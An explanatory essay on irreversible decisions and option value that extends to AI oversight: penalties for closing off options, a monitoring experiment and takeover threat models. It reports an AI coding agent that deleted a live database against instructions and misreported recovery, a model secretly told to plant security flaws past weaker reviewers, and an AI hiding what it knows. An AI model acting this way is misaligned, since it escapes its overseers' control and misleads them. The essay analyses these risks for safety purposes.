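A board that can't afford to learn from its mistakes may be able to learn before it commits. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in separate work the same year, showed that this possibility strengthens the case for postponing an irreversible decision. Suppose closing the factories gains 100 units with a probability of 60% and loses 120 with a probability of 40%. Committing now is worth

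0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 120 = 12

on average. If a study costing 10 units would reveal the answer, the board could close the factories only if the news was good:

0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 − 10 = 50.

A board that looked only at the 12 would approve the closures and miss a better choice. The study would be worth buying at any price below 48 units, the average loss it prevents.

Few studies give a certain answer. If this one is right 80% of the time, whichever answer is true, acting on its result is worth 28.4 units after subtracting the study's cost. If it is right 60% of the time, that value falls to 6.8, and the board would do better to commit at once. The study has to be right at least 65% of the time to be worth its cost. A board could compare this threshold with a forecaster's record on such questions, if one exists.

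Waiting may have no value if only acting would reveal the missing information. Fisher and Hanemann's *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) distinguishes this kind of information from the kind people can get without acting. Biologists can study the medicinal plants in a forest that is still standing, but an oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is enough oil under the seabed. If only closing the factories would show whether the closures work, the odds will still be 60 to 40 next year, and the board will have lost a year and any money it spent on the study.

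In that case, a small trial that the company can end is worth more than waiting. If the company can try the plan on a share *s* of the business, expand if it succeeds and stop if it fails, the average result is

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 120*s* = 60 − 48*s*.

A trial on a tenth of the business gives 55.2 units, better than paying for the perfect study. A trial on half of it gives 36, and adopting the plan everywhere gives 12 again. Fisher and Hanemann stress that much depends on how large a trial must be to provide the information.

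Delay can itself do permanent harm. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to weighing environmental costs and benefits, gives the example of climate change, where postponing action avoids spending that could not be recovered but allows more warming. A rival might take the pump maker's customers while the board studied the closures. The value of waiting can also be minor, as in a study of Costa Rican forests cited by the OECD, where it mattered much less than valuing the forest correctly.

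### Committing in stages

The pump maker can try to turn one irreversible decision into several smaller ones. It could stop production at one factory but keep the machines and pay the skilled workers to stay available for two years. If the service contracts disappoint, it can reopen the factory.

Someone has to judge beforehand whether it could reopen, since half the workers might take other jobs within a year even with the payments. The stage also has to last long enough to reveal a problem, as the heart-drug trial did. A small stage may not resemble the full plan. For example, a rival might ignore service contracts in one region but cut its prices when the company offers them everywhere.

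People and AI systems can easily misjudge what they can undo. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then told him he couldn't restore the data. He tried the platform's restore function anyway and recovered it.

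The agent was wrong about what could be undone, and a staged plan depends on getting that right. Lemkin was lucky that the error was pessimistic. An agent that wrongly treated the data as backed up might delete the only copy and report that all was well. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones so that an agent's experiments couldn't reach real records, which is a better safeguard than asking the agent what is reversible.

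A company can test a backup by restoring it on a spare machine, but it can't rehearse reopening a factory that has been closed for two years. A step may also be only partly reversible. According to the OECD chapter, a cleared rainforest may grow back, but with different ecological features. The board therefore has to estimate what it would cost to undo a step and how much of the original would return.

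### Penalties for closing off options

Another approach is to make a planner pay for every option its plan removes. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, build on two earlier methods. *Relative reachability* penalises an action that makes desirable situations harder to reach. *Attainable utility preservation* penalises an action that changes how well a system could pursue a range of other goals. Overman and Bayati replace those goals with scores from several reviewers, which can be weaker AI systems. The penalty for action *a* is

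Δ(*a*) = Σ |*q*ᵢ(*a*) − *q*ᵢ(*a*₀)|,

where *q*ᵢ is the score from reviewer *i* and *a*₀ is a safe default. The system chooses the action with the highest value of *U*(*a*) − λΔ(*a*), where *U* is the planner's own score and λ sets how cautious to be.

Suppose the default is to keep both factories open, and the planner rates closing them 12 points higher. Three reviewers score how well the company could raise production, keep skilled staff and supply spare parts. They give 8, 7 and 9 to the default and 3, 4 and 7 to closure, so the penalty for closure is 5 + 3 + 2 = 10, which is then multiplied by λ. If λ is 1, closure still scores 2 points higher than the default, but if λ is 1.5, it scores 3 points lower.

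The right value of λ is hard to know in advance, so Overman and Bayati adjust it after each decision:

new λ = λ + η(loss − α),

where α is the average loss people will accept and η is the size of the adjustment. With a target of 5%, one total failure raises λ as much as nineteen successes lower it.

The experiment used 300 real software problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three solutions to each, and about half the time it had secret instructions to plant a security flaw in the most thorough one. A weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed each solution ten times. The least thorough solution, which never contained a planted flaw, was the default.

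| Rule for choosing | Planted flaws accepted | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Always the most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The weaker reviewers kept the stronger model close to the 5% target, which is encouraging given the capability gap, but the target meant giving up about half the problems that the most thorough solutions would have solved. The method also received immediate feedback on whether each accepted solution contained a flaw. Overman and Bayati prove that late feedback makes little difference in the long run, but a delay of 100 decisions can still add up to 10 percentage points to the bound on average loss after 1,000 decisions, which is far more decisions than any company would make about closing pairs of factories.

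Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes, because it controls an average. It becomes more cautious only after a failure, which is too late if the failure was a ruined plant. The method also needs a default that people already know to be safe, and keeping both factories open may not qualify, because it could bankrupt the company. Someone also has to decide which options the reviewers should score. If nobody asks whether the company could still make pumps without seals, a plan can remove that option without penalty.

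### Leaving people able to choose

The Alignment Research Center proposed a shorter-term test in its 2021 report on *eliciting latent knowledge*, or getting an AI system to reveal what it knows. The overseer would ask whether a plan keeps people safe, informed and able to choose later, rather than whether its distant results will be good. If people are still safe, informed and able to choose next year, they can ask the same question about the year after.

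For the pump maker, this replaces a prediction about year seven with one about next year. It also helps with flaws nobody could foresee. If a chemist invents a coating that makes repairs unnecessary, a company that still has a factory and a cash reserve can adapt. Keeping an idle factory and spare cash costs money, so the board still has to decide how much the freedom to change course is worth.

Someone also has to judge whether people would really be informed and free. The board may keep the legal right to replace the planner when no one else can run the billing, and the directors may feel well informed because they read weekly reports that the planner writes. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, uses the example of an AI system that guards a diamond. The camera could go on showing the diamond after a thief had taken it, and the system might have information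 about the theft that it doesn't report. The report gives a counterexample to every training method it considers for making such a system answer honestly. The shorter horizon makes prediction easier, but a planner with information the overseer lacks still has an advantage.

### First critical tries

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the most extreme version of the argument about traps in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Developers can test an AI system as much as they like before it is powerful enough to overwhelm humanity, but their methods have to keep working afterwards, when a failure would leave nobody to correct it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test for years on the ground but can't bring back for repairs.

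Yudkowsky's earlier argument is that people can't judge such a system's plans by inspecting them. Even an overseer who understood every plan would face a further problem, because they would have no test results from the conditions that matter most.

This is more worrying the more those conditions differ from the earlier ones. Engineers sometimes succeed the first time, as when the James Webb Space Telescope unfolded in space as planned, but a telescope doesn't behave differently because someone is testing it. An AI system that is too weak to take over has a reason to behave well whatever its goals are, and it may lose that reason when it becomes strong enough to succeed. Developers can still learn a great deal from weaker systems' mistakes about faults that show up at every level of ability.

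In a 2024 essay on "first critical tries", Carlsmith asks whether such a moment has to arrive at all. He focuses on the first time that AI systems could disempower humanity if they tried, and separates four ways this could come about:

- A single system could do it alone.
- Several systems could do it by coordinating.
- Many systems could do it without coordinating, if they all sought power within a short period.
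- Many systems could do it without coordinating, over a much longer period.

Carlsmith thinks people could plausibly ensure that no single AI system is ever able to take over alone, and that they should try. Once companies use superhuman systems throughout the economy, it is harder to prevent many systems from being able to take over together. That wouldn't necessarily be a disaster, because systems that could take over might not try.

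A pump maker can limit what its AI planner controls and treat handing over the service contracts as a small, reversible step. That step may be harder to reverse if ten thousand other companies hand similar work to copies of the same system. A shared fault could then affect all of them at once, and they would compete for the few engineers who still knew how to do the work. The pump maker's board can list the powers it is giving away, but it can't tell from its own records how many other boards have done the same.
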